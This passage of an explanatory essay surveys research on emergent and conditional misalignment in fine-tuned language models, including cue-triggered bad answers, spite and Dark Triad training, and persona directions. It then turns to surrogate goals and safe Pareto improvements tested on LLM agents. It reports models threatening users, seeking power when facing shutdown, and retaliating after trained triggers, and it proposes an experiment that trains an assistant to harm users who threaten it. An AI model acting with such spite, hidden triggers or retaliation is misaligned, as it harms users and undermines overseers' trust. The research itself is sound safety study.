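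The rule's condition widened from fish recipes to anything connected with the sea, and its behaviour widened from poisoning food to giving bad answers in general. If Alice's condition widened in the same way, she would take revenge on people who merely resembled thieves. If her behaviour widened instead, she would punish nobody until a real theft, but would then start lying to her customers as well.

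Developers have tried to prevent emergent misalignment by mixing good examples in with the bad, training on good examples afterwards, and changing the prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable. Dubiński and colleagues found that each treatment made models look much better on standard questions, but misalignment returned when a question contained a cue from the training data. The table shows how often this happened.

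| Fine-tuning examples | Model | Cue in the test | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisoned fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | Fishing or the sea | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversations | GPT-4.1 | A request to answer as a Python string | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | GPT-4o | A request to answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
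| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | A note that the answer is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The effects differ greatly in size. After 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave bad answers only about 0.4 per cent of the time, even with the cue. The teaching frame left a clear effect in GPT-4.1 but almost none in GPT-4o, where the rate with the cue was 0.3 per cent.

Inoculation prompting comes closest to stating a scope condition explicitly. During fine-tuning, developers add an instruction that accounts for the bad behaviour, hoping that the model will behave well once they remove it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, under an instruction to answer trivia wrongly but handle every other input "truthfully and helpfully". When they kept the instruction in place and asked about other things, it did not confine the bad behaviour to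 trivia. The model gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6 per cent if another model, Qwen3-32B, had written them.

On-policy training, which trains a model on its own answers, usually requires a smaller change because the answers are already close to what the model would have produced. In GPT-4.1, it also narrowed the condition under which misalignment appeared, so that two reworded versions of the instruction no longer produced it. It helped DeepSeek-V3.1 too, but not Qwen3-32B.

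Adding the reasoning behind each answer to the training data also helped. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate under the original instruction fell from 18.4 per cent to 3.1 per cent. Some of this drop came from other changes in the data, because training on the same answers without the reasoning led to a rate of 6.3 per cent. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning provides an innocent explanation for the answers, for example that the user wants a wrong one. If so, a model might generalise less from examples of retaliation that explain why it was necessary than from examples without an explanation.

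An instruction's wording can also matter more than its meaning in triggering a trained trait. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on answers that matched Hitler's biography, paired with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without any instruction, most of the models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. The original instruction brought the persona back almost every time, and the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", did so in a substantial share of answers. A rule against retaliating towards people who have made no threat might likewise set off retaliation, because it contains the same words as the training examples. But results in the Hitler experiment varied widely between training runs, and with a different inoculation instruction, only very similar wording revived the persona.

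### Why a narrow lesson spreads

One common explanation is that fine-tuning changes which character a model plays. *A Case for Model Persona Research*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, loosely defines latent personas as collections of correlated tendencies. Models learn from their original training text which traits go together, so fine-tuning that brings out some of a persona's traits may bring out the rest. The Center hopes to explain cases such as Bing Chat, a chatbot that was briefly prone to threatening its users. The traits that concern the Center include spitefulness and sadism, because it would rather a misaligned AI were indifferent to people than actively malicious.

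The inference resembles Bob's when he judged Alice by how she treated someone who pushed into a queue. Suppose a model starts with a 1 per cent probability that an author is malicious, and that a malicious author is 50 times as likely as a decent one to supply insecure code unasked. A single example raises the probability to about one third, which affects what the model writes on every subject. If the user asked for insecure code to use in a class, a decent author would be as likely as a malicious one to supply it, so the probability stays at 1 per cent.

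Nadaf tested whether a model has a structure of this kind before any harmful fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed the same text twice, after one prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and another that described the same speaker as careful. The difference in the model's internal activity isolates how it represents the kind of person speaking. Across four unrelated subjects, these differences lay largely along the same few directions.

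Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's activity throughout a harmful fine-tuning run. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to 0.0 per cent, whereas removing the same number of random directions left them at 27.5 per cent. When Nadaf added the directions to the original model, which had received no harmful training, misaligned answers increased with the strength of the addition, reaching 45.4 per cent. Adding a random direction at the same strength had no such effect.

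This is strong evidence that a general disposition can spread a narrow lesson to other subjects, though it comes from one author and one model. But the removal also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, which fell from 0.902 to 0.000 on Nadaf's measure. Part of that fall is automatic, because the behaviour is measured with the same ratings as misalignment. Nadaf also can't rule out that the model lost all ability to portray bad characters. If revenge depends on a similar structure, developers who removed the general hostility might also remove the deterrent.

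Removing the directions only after training was much less effective. Doing so while a misaligned model was generating answers reduced the misalignment by only about 36 per cent, and three attempts to edit the finished model's weights left the disposition in place.

Other work suggests that models can learn narrow misalignment, but less easily than the broad kind. Dubiński and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that the two have distinct internal representations and that fine-tuning produces broad misalignment by default. Emergent misalignment may also be less common than the well-known cases suggest. Nadaf, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report that it largely fails to reproduce across models with openly available weights.

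Personas may matter less in more capable systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that if an AI were a perfectly rational utility maximiser, its utility function, beliefs and decision theory would fully determine its behaviour. Like Alice, such a system would have a reason to protect its scope condition. The Center says it may revise its view as reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding results, becomes more important.

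### Training spite and other dark traits

Hunter and colleagues trained models to be spiteful, which is closer to revenge than writing insecure code or poisoned recipes. In three models, they strengthened one of 24 traits at a time and measured the effect on the others. Fine-tuning on 50 examples of spitefulness raised compliance with harmful requests by 1.2 standard deviations, punitiveness by 0.65 and power-seeking by 0.43. The spite was not limited to people who had made threats.

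Some of this spillover may have little to do with spite. Fine-tuning on cooperation raised punitiveness by 0.62, almost as much as spite did, and raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84. In one of the three models, Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning on other traits raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 on average. Hunter and colleagues suggest that almost any further training may undo part of the character developers gave the model. Some of the harmful requests were also for help retaliating against a particular person, which is close to what the spite training taught.

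The influence ran mostly in one direction. Fine-tuning on narcissism, power-seeking or acquiring resources changed spitefulness by at most 0.17, but fine-tuning on virtue ethics raised it by 0.56, which human psychology gives little reason to expect. Across all pairs of traits, the correlations found in people only weakly predicted the models' spillover (rank correlation 0.32). A developer therefore can't predict which traits will accompany spite in a model just from those that accompany it in humans.

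Across successful runs with all the training and prompting methods, the effect on other traits was typically about a quarter as large as the effect on the intended one. The pattern of spillover depended on the method, with a rank correlation of only 0.42 between fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. This difference matters for the Center on Long-Term Risk's commitment and competition routes, because agents that learn by playing against one another usually learn from rewards. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once.

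Even training on questionnaire answers can change a model broadly. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models on the highest-scoring answers to questionnaires that psychologists use to measure narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others strategically). The Machiavellianism set contained only 36 items, each answered "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree".

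After this training, the Machiavellian models endorsed harmful actions in 54 per cent of dilemmas where neither the consequences nor moral rules could justify the harm, compared with 22 per cent for the original models. The Machiavellian models also lied for gain slightly more often, on average 1.43 times in three opportunities compared with 1.03, and their scores for emotional empathy fell.

The traits did not stay separate. Training that targeted Machiavellianism also raised psychopathy from 2.16 to 3.86 on a five-point scale and narcissism from 2.65 to 3.60. The models scored highest on Machiavellianism whichever trait the training targeted, but they had also scored highest on it before training, so the ranking alone shows little. All the tests asked for a number or a choice between two options, and a model that has learned to describe itself as ruthless may do so in other questionnaires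 without treating anyone ruthlessly.

Selfish traits can also spread without turning fully into malice. In an informal experiment, an independent researcher fine-tuned a Qwen model on 6,000 examples of Machiavellian conduct at work, after filtering out openly malicious ones. The model then sought influence in very different settings, such as running a gaming guild or facing its own shutdown. The experiment shows this spread more clearly than it supports the researcher's conclusion that power-seeking and general misalignment are separate traits. On a scale from 1 to 100, the model averaged 54 for power-seeking and 46 for misalignment, a modest difference.

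### Malice and justified retaliation

Most of the training examples in these experiments show unprovoked wrongdoing or ill will. A model may learn something different from retaliation against a thief. Decent people sometimes retaliate too, so one example of retaliation is weak evidence that its author is malicious.

Many examples that are each weak evidence of a malicious author can together be strong evidence. Suppose a malicious author is one and a half times as likely as a decent one to write each act of retaliation. One example leaves the probability of a malicious author close to 1 per cent, but ten raise it to 37 per cent and twenty to 97 per cent, if the model treats them as independent. Developers could counter this by including signs of decency in the same examples. The assistant might spare the thief's family, for instance, or stop as soon as it had its property back. A decent author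 would then be at least as likely as a malicious one to write such examples.

The control in which models were trained on insecure code requested for teaching is the best evidence that a justification limits the spread, but later results make it less convincing. GPT-4.1 also became misaligned after that training when the test resembled a request for teaching material. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nadaf found that the first step of fine-tuning moved the model slightly further towards misalignment when the insecure code had no teaching justification. By the end of training, however, models trained with the justification gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 per cent for models trained without it.

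The comparison with retaliation is also imperfect, because a teacher who asks for insecure code wants to receive it, whereas a thief does not want Alice to harm him. The teaching examples have no victim, while examples of justified retaliation have one and give a reason for hurting him. If the persona explanation is right, a model trained on examples of justified retaliation might also acquire the traits that accompany justified revenge in human writing. Those could include loyalty, as Lewis's "package deal" suggests, or the readiness to punish insults found in honour cultures, without any general ill will.

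### The missing experiment

None of these experiments trained a model to retaliate only against people who threaten it and then measured its behaviour in other situations. Nobody seems to have published such a test, though one could be part of a larger study. Researchers could run one by fine-tuning copies of the same model on different sets of conversations.

| What the assistant does in training | Why researchers would include it |
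|---|---|
| Harms users who have carried out a threat and treats everyone else well | This is the disposition in question |
| Does the same harm to users picked at random | Shows whether provocation limits the spread |
| Refuses to give in to threats and harms nobody | Shows whether hostility spreads further than firmness |
| Has ordinary helpful conversations | Shows how much any fine-tuning changes the model |

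Researchers would also need to test the model before training. In preliminary work for their surrogate-goal experiment, Oesterheld and colleagues found that some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, and that even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. A model that already resisted every threat would learn little from examples of firmness.

The most useful test cases would be near misses, such as a customer who bargains hard, a worker who announces a strike, someone who passes on a warning, or a user who made a threat last week and has since apologised. Researchers should also ask the model about unrelated matters just after a real threat, because conditional misalignment would appear then. They could check whether the model gives the threatener bad medical advice or mistreats the next person it deals with.

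Telling spite from acceptable punishment would be difficult. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that developers will sometimes want agents to punish uncooperative behaviour, and suggests examining the reasoning behind each punishment. Developers could also apply the test Bob could use on Alice, checking whether the model still retaliates to its own detriment when nobody could find out.

Researchers could do part of the scoring with a rubric from *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), which a judging model uses to grade how strongly a reply threatens the user. The judging model looks for menace in the assistant's own voice, directed at the user it is talking to. An offer to end the conversation does not count as a threat unless the assistant uses it to extract something beyond civil conduct, or suggests some further harm, such as damage to the user's files.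 The rubric does not cover whether the user made a threat first, so researchers would have to record that separately.

They would also need many answers. If a model misbehaves 0.41 per cent of the time, as GPT-4o did after its 10,000 helpful conversations, it takes about 730 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad answer.

The scope condition would have held if the model trained to punish threateners behaved like the one trained on ordinary conversations when nobody had threatened it, and did nothing after a threat beyond what its examples had taught. Good behaviour without threats would not be enough, because the model trained on poisoned fish recipes also behaved well until somebody mentioned the sea.

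## Resisting threats without acquiring hostility

Alice wanted a taste for revenge only for its effect on Bob. She might get a similar effect, or at least limit the harm he does, without coming to want anyone hurt. Such alternatives can also change her other choices, though mostly by making her stubborn or wasteful.

### Keeping to a policy

In the base game, Alice doesn't decide whether to retaliate until after the theft, when retaliation is no longer worth it. An agent that follows updateless decision theory works out beforehand which policy for responding to everything it might observe does best on average by its values. It then follows that policy even when another action would now be better.

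Suppose Alice thinks there is a one in ten chance that Bob will take the 10 even if her policy is to retaliate. That policy gives her −1.4 on average. Never retaliating gives her −10, because Bob then always takes the money. She therefore adopts the policy of retaliating, and if Bob robs her anyway, she gives up 4 to punish him and gets no satisfaction from it.

Her values haven't changed, so she counts a theft followed by retaliation as a loss of 14, whatever weapon she owns. She has no reason to leave bait or to buy a bigger weapon than deterrence requires. She can also let some offences go. If she can be sure that Bob took the 10 by accident, her best policy is to spare him, because no policy of hers could have stopped him. If there are ten copies of her, she can adopt a policy under which only one of them retaliates. If she had instead acquired a taste for revenge, she would have had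 to foresee these exceptions and write them into her scope condition.

A policy can still harm people it could never have deterred. Suppose some thieves don't know that Alice retaliates. Sparing them would save her 4 each time, but then Bob could rob her safely by taking care not to find out. If enough thieves would do this, her best policy is to punish the ignorant ones too. Alice also needs to define what counts as a threat, and refusing all blackmail will lose her some honest trades.

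Two agents with firm policies can end up in conflict even when neither has wronged the other. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a contested resource. If each does so before it can check what the other has done, the two have committed to a conflict. Promising to back down if the demands are incompatible may not help, because the other side could exploit the promise by asking for more. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, points out that agents that can verify each other's decision procedures may find aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive.

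DiGiovanni treats the resolution to follow updateless decision theory as a commitment in itself, which means Bob needs evidence that Alice has made it. He won't find a desire for revenge in her code, so he has to be convinced that she will carry out a policy even though doing so will be against her interest at the time.

A policy that developers put in a language model's instructions can also apply too broadly. Oesterheld and colleagues told their models never to give in to ineffective threats and always to give in to highly effective ones, with examples of each. In one example of an "effective threat", an employee would resign and take insider knowledge to a competitor unless the employer granted a reasonable raise. Apart from the insider knowledge, this is an ordinary pay negotiation.

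### Moving the target of a threat

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term in a 2017 post. If Alice adopts the surrogate goal from Baumann's example, which is to prevent the creation of a platinum sphere 42.82 cm across, Bob will threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening her life or property.

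In an earlier example, Bob demanded $1,000 from Alice and threatened to destroy $10,000 of hers, which would cost him $500. Suppose she pays 80 per cent of the time, whichever threat he makes, and he carries out the threat whenever she refuses. Suppose also that making the sphere costs him about $500, just little enough for him to prefer it to destroying her money. The table shows the average results of each threat, with Alice's losses measured by her original values.

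| Alice's response to threats | Bob's gain | Alice's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 80% of the time | $700 | $2,800 |
| Pays 80% of the time, with a surrogate goal | $700 | $800 |
| Never pays | −$500 | $10,000 |
| Never pays, with a surrogate goal | −$500 | $0 |

The surrogate goal saves Alice the $2,000 that she lost on average when Bob carried out his threats. But she still pays him as often as before, and he has the same reason to threaten her. Baumann acknowledges that surrogate goals do not prevent losses to extortion or stop a malicious agent from gaining power through it.

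If Bob knows that Alice never pays, he has no reason to threaten her, but she loses everything if he threatens her anyway. Refusing to pay is better for her than the surrogate goal alone only if it prevents more than 92 per cent of threats. Baumann notes that she can do both, and suggests adopting the surrogate goal first so that if threateners punish her for refusing, the punishment falls on the surrogate.

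Baumann's requirement of non-interference explains why the sphere has such an exact size. Spheres of that size hardly ever occur naturally, so Alice rarely has to choose between preventing one and getting something she wanted before. But threats to create them can still affect her spending. By her new values, each sphere threat costs her $2,800 on average, so she would pay up to that much to prevent one, perhaps by buying up platinum. By her old values, preventing it is worth only $800, so up to $2,000 of that spending is wasted. Before the change, though, she would have paid the same $2,800 to prevent a threat to her property.

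DiGiovanni points out that an agent can deflect threats without broadly changing its preferences, by responding to surrogate threats as if it minded them. Alice would pay 80 per cent of the time when Bob threatened to make a sphere, while remaining indifferent to spheres. To give Bob a small reason to choose the sphere, she could respond to that threat as she would to a slightly more expensive one against her property. She would then have no reason to overspend on platinum. But she would sometimes have to pay to prevent something she doesn't mind, so this approach depends on her ability to keep to a policy.

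The difference between adopting a surrogate goal and only changing responses to threats matters if developers restrict how an AI system may change itself. DiGiovanni imagines that developers forbid their system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems had wiped out humanity, the system could no longer get approval for a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult humans. The system would then decide for itself what counts as a surrogate goal, and it might misjudge what it is adding to its values. A system that only changed its responses to threats might not need the exception.

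### Keeping threats on the surrogate

Baumann also wants the surrogate goal to be unrelated to what Alice originally cares about. If her surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a threat to kill her would target both goals. Even with an unrelated goal, Bob might threaten both to kill her and to create the sphere, to put more pressure on her. Baumann therefore suggests making the harm grow with the size of the sphere, so that Bob can increase the pressure by threatening to make a bigger one.

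The surrogate goal must also be credible. If Bob doesn't believe that Alice cares about spheres, he will threaten her property and she will respond as she would have before, so Baumann concludes that she is no worse off. If she instead had a taste for revenge that Bob didn't believe in, she would be worse off, because he would rob her and she would lose another 4 by retaliating. Both caring about spheres and a taste for revenge are hard to prove, because a goal that never affects her ordinary conduct leaves little evidence.

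Baumann's remaining requirement is threatener-neutrality, meaning that threatening Alice should become neither more nor less attractive. If the sphere cost Bob $700, a sphere threat would bring him $660 on average, so he would go back to threatening her property for $700. If it cost him $300, he would choose the sphere and gain $740, and some people who had found threats not quite worthwhile would start making them. The ideal sphere would cost him just under $500.

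Alice may not know Bob's costs that precisely. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener who privately knows the cost of carrying out each threat, including the effect on his reputation. Suppose destroying Alice's property costs some threateners $500 and others $300. A sphere that costs $490 to destroy deflects only the first group. One that costs $290 deflects both, but the first group now gains $742 from each threat instead of $700. Alice therefore has to weigh deflecting more threats against attracting more of them.

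These costs can also change. Advances in mining could make the sphere cheaper, and heavy demand for platinum could make it more expensive. Baumann suggests replacing the single surrogate with a rule that picks one for each set of circumstances, so that the surrogate stays about as vulnerable as the original goal.

A threat to make Alice's sphere puts pressure only on her, but a threat to her life also puts pressure on her relatives. Someone who wants to coerce the whole family may therefore still threaten her life, unless the family members have coordinated their surrogate goals.

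Baumann suggests, while calling it debatable, that strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books might be a human form of surrogate goal. If they are, surrogate goals can lead to hostility, because some people attack those who burn such things. An agent with both a surrogate goal and a desire for revenge might retaliate against someone for making a sphere as fiercely as it would for a murder.

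### Making conflict less costly

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that makes some of them better off and none worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done. In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) ask whether players who leave a game to representatives can give them better instructions than simply to play it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) give the example of two parties who would otherwise go to war over territory. The parties could avoid fighting, without worsening either side's prospects, by accepting a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

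*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) works through an example based on Chicken, in which each player dares or swerves. Before playing, the players agree that their choices will only be tokens, and they commit to a real outcome for each combination of choices.

| Tokens chosen | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
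| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

If both tokens are "dare", a lottery makes both players actually dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise. For the other combinations, the second player takes an action he would normally never choose, which gives the first player 8 and him nothing. A payment then divides the 8 between them.

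Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the agreement preserves the strategic structure of the game, and a player who would have dared before should still dare. Each player can see that the agreement is safe without predicting what the other would have done. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested such agreements on randomly generated games and found that allowing payments made improvements substantially more frequent and larger.

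Less harmful punishments can bring back some of the incentives of vengefulness if they don't preserve the structure of the game. Suppose that in the base game Alice fines Bob 19 instead of retaliating, and keeps the money. After a theft, Bob ends at −9 instead of −10, and Alice ends at +9 instead of −14. Both are better off than under retaliation, but Alice would now rather be robbed than left alone, so she has a reason to leave bait even though her values have not changed. She could avoid this by keeping less of the fine than she lost in the theft and giving the rest away.

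Making conflict less destructive can also make agents bargain harder. In the earlier dispute over 20 units, Alice demanded 13 only if she thought the risk of a fight was below 43 per cent, because she would lose 4 in a fight. Suppose she and Bob agree to honour the result of a simulated fight that destroys nothing. She then loses nothing on average if he refuses, so she will demand 13 however likely he is to refuse.

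DiGiovanni expects others to anticipate this and to join such an agreement only if joining does not raise the demands they face. This could mean that Alice must demand what she would have demanded if Bob hadn't joined, or what she would have demanded if she had known in advance that he wouldn't join. If she demands 60 per cent whether or not he joins, but would have demanded only 50 if she had known that he would stay out, she meets the first condition but not the second. DiGiovanni regards it as an open question how others would define the requirement.

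DiGiovanni and colleagues study programs that can read each other and renegotiate. In their example, two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. The first time is worth 3 to one user and 1 to the other, and the second is worth the reverse. The third is worth 1 to each, and not meeting is worth 0 to both. If each assistant insists on its own user's favourite, there is no meeting. A renegotiating program first bargains as it otherwise would. If the result is wasteful and the other program accepts the same improvement, it switches to that improvement. Here both could switch to the third time.

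DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about beliefs, each player expects to do at least as well with some program of this kind as without one. One assumption is that she doesn't expect others to punish her for being willing to renegotiate. They also assume that the programs can read each other's code exactly, which real agents may not be able to do.

A hostile value can prevent such agreements. Suppose Alice values each unit Bob loses at *w*. A real fight destroys 4 of her units and 4 of his, so it leaves her worse off than a simulated fight by 4 − 4*w*. She still prefers the simulation when *w* is 0.3, but she prefers the real fight when *w* is above 1. In the earlier case where retaliation injured bystanders, she needed a *w* of about 2.8 to carry it out, which would make her insist on a real fight against anyone who had wronged her.

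Some agreements don't require agents to inspect each other's values or code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) considers promises that others can check afterwards from how the game went, such as a promise not to take certain actions.

### Teaching language models to mind burning money

Oesterheld and colleagues tested how well language-model agents could adopt the surrogate goal of preventing people from burning their own money, and what else changed when they did. GPT-4 generated 101 scenarios, which the researchers filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants David, a restaurant owner, to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about his business. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much of its own money as it would have spent on spreading the rumours. Each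 scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

The researchers wanted each modified agent to give in to the surrogate threat as often as the original agent gave in to the ordinary one. Otherwise its behaviour was supposed to stay the same. They compared several methods:

- **Prompting:** the instructions explain surrogate goals, ask the model to adopt this one, and give examples of how to tell surrogate threats from other situations.
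- **Fine-tuning:** the researchers trained GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats with the responses that it or GPT-4 had given to ordinary ones, using 69 scenarios for training and the other 32 for testing. They also trained it to keep its responses to ordinary threats and to ignore pointless ones.
- **The three-step method:** the model first decides whether a text contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat in a new context, and then responds to the rewritten text in another. If it doesn't, the model responds to the original text.

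They also tried a version of the three-step method in which they fine-tuned the model to do the rewriting.

Fine-tuning came closest to the intended responses to surrogate threats. The three-step method was a close second, and prompting did much worse. Fine-tuning worked surprisingly well even in runs where the training responses never mentioned surrogate goals. GPT-3.5 learned better from its own responses than from GPT-4's.

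### Effects where nobody made a threat

The researchers worried that an agent with this goal might, for example, waste resources campaigning against art installations that involve burning banknotes. So they built a separate set of 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody made a threat. In 266 of them, someone planned to burn the money, and in the other 950 it might burn by accident. The agent had to choose between trying to save the money and doing something else. The table shows roughly how much each method changed the probability that the agent would try to save the money.

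| Method | Approximate change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Three-step method | 1–5, depending on the model |
| Prompting, with written reasoning | Just over 5 |
| Fine-tuning, combined with the prompt | About 9 |
| Prompting, without written reasoning | More than 10 |

To calculate the figures in the table, the researchers estimated how often the agent chose to save the money in each scenario, before and after the change, and squared the difference. They averaged the squares over all the scenarios, correcting for the limited number of answers. The figures are rough square roots of those averages.

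Squaring gives large changes more weight. The result would be 5 per cent if the probability changed by 5 points in every scenario, but also if it changed by 50 points in one scenario in a hundred and stayed the same in the rest, although the average change would then be only half a point. So the figures can't show whether a method changed behaviour slightly everywhere or a great deal in a few cases, or whether it made the agent more or less eager to save money. The correction makes the estimates of the squared differences accurate on average, but the square roots of those estimates are not.

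Fine-tuning worked best for surrogate threats, but it changed behaviour elsewhere more than the three-step method did. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall because they think a change of more than 10 per cent would be unacceptable in most circumstances.

Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on scores in standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus much worse at some of these tests, apparently because the model refused to answer more often, but the prompt did not have this effect on GPT-4.

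In a test of attitudes, none of the methods greatly changed which statements the models agreed with. This is some evidence that adopting a surrogate goal doesn't bring hostile traits. But the models often refused to answer, so only 197 statements could be compared, and just 22 of them concerned narcissism, psychopathy or Machiavellianism. The test could easily have missed a small change in hostile attitudes.

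### Why separate contexts help

If the first step of the three-step method finds no surrogate threat, the model receives the original text with no mention of surrogate goals, so it responds as it would have without a surrogate goal. Any real change in its behaviour must therefore come from a mistake in detection.

Separate contexts also help with real surrogate threats. Oesterheld and colleagues worried that a model that recognized a surrogate threat might give in less readily, because the threat would not truly harm the user. Explaining surrogate goals to the model might also make its answers read more like a game theory text. In the three-step method, the model that makes the decision is shown only an ordinary threat.

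The protection therefore depends on the detector correctly identifying when someone is making a coercive threat to literally burn their own banknotes. In early trials, some models gave in to some pointless threats because they interpreted "burning money" as wasting it, so the researchers clarified the prompt.

If the detector wrongly flags a plan to burn banknotes in an art performance, the second step may invent a threat against the user, and the third may advise the user to give in to someone who demanded nothing. If the detector misses a real surrogate threat, the model will probably ignore the threat as pointless. That doesn't harm the user on that occasion, but if threateners learn that surrogate threats often fail, they will go back to ordinary ones.

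Developers could use the same arrangement to confine a vengeful response. They could leave the model unchanged and, only if a separate step detected a threat, add an instruction to retaliate. Ordinary conversations would not contain the instruction unless that step raised a false alarm, in which case the model would attack an innocent person. The instruction might also affect whatever else the model did in that context. Oesterheld and colleagues did not test this.

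### Limits of the experiment

The experiment used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are several generations behind current models. Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. Because GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, the three-step method gave usable answers in only 55 of its 101 scenarios. More capable models might detect threats better, but they might also recognize more readily that a threat was artificial.

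Each agent made a single decision, whether to give in. In a longer conflict, the right response to a surrogate threat may be unclear. The researchers give the example of a victim who could answer a negative advertising campaign with a positive one. If the threatener only burned money, it is hard to say what the equivalent response would be.

No threatener in the experiment chose which threat to make, so the results show that an agent can respond as intended, but not that threateners would target the surrogate goal instead. The agents also could not edit their own goals, so the experiment did not test whether they would keep the surrogate goal. The non-threat scenarios all concerned money that might burn, and a filter removed any that contained a threat, so they did not test how an agent would treat a strike notice or a hard bargain.

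The goal was harmless, which limits what we can infer from the results about vengefulness. An agent that tries too hard to save banknotes wastes some time or money, but the same error rate in an agent that wanted revenge would hurt people. The training examples also contained little to suggest a malicious author, so the mechanism that seems to cause emergent misalignment may never have been active.

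No one seems to have published a replication with newer models. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page for 2026 lists related work to evaluate whether models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni plans to begin such tests with conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents. His informal impression is that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when he gives them substantial background.
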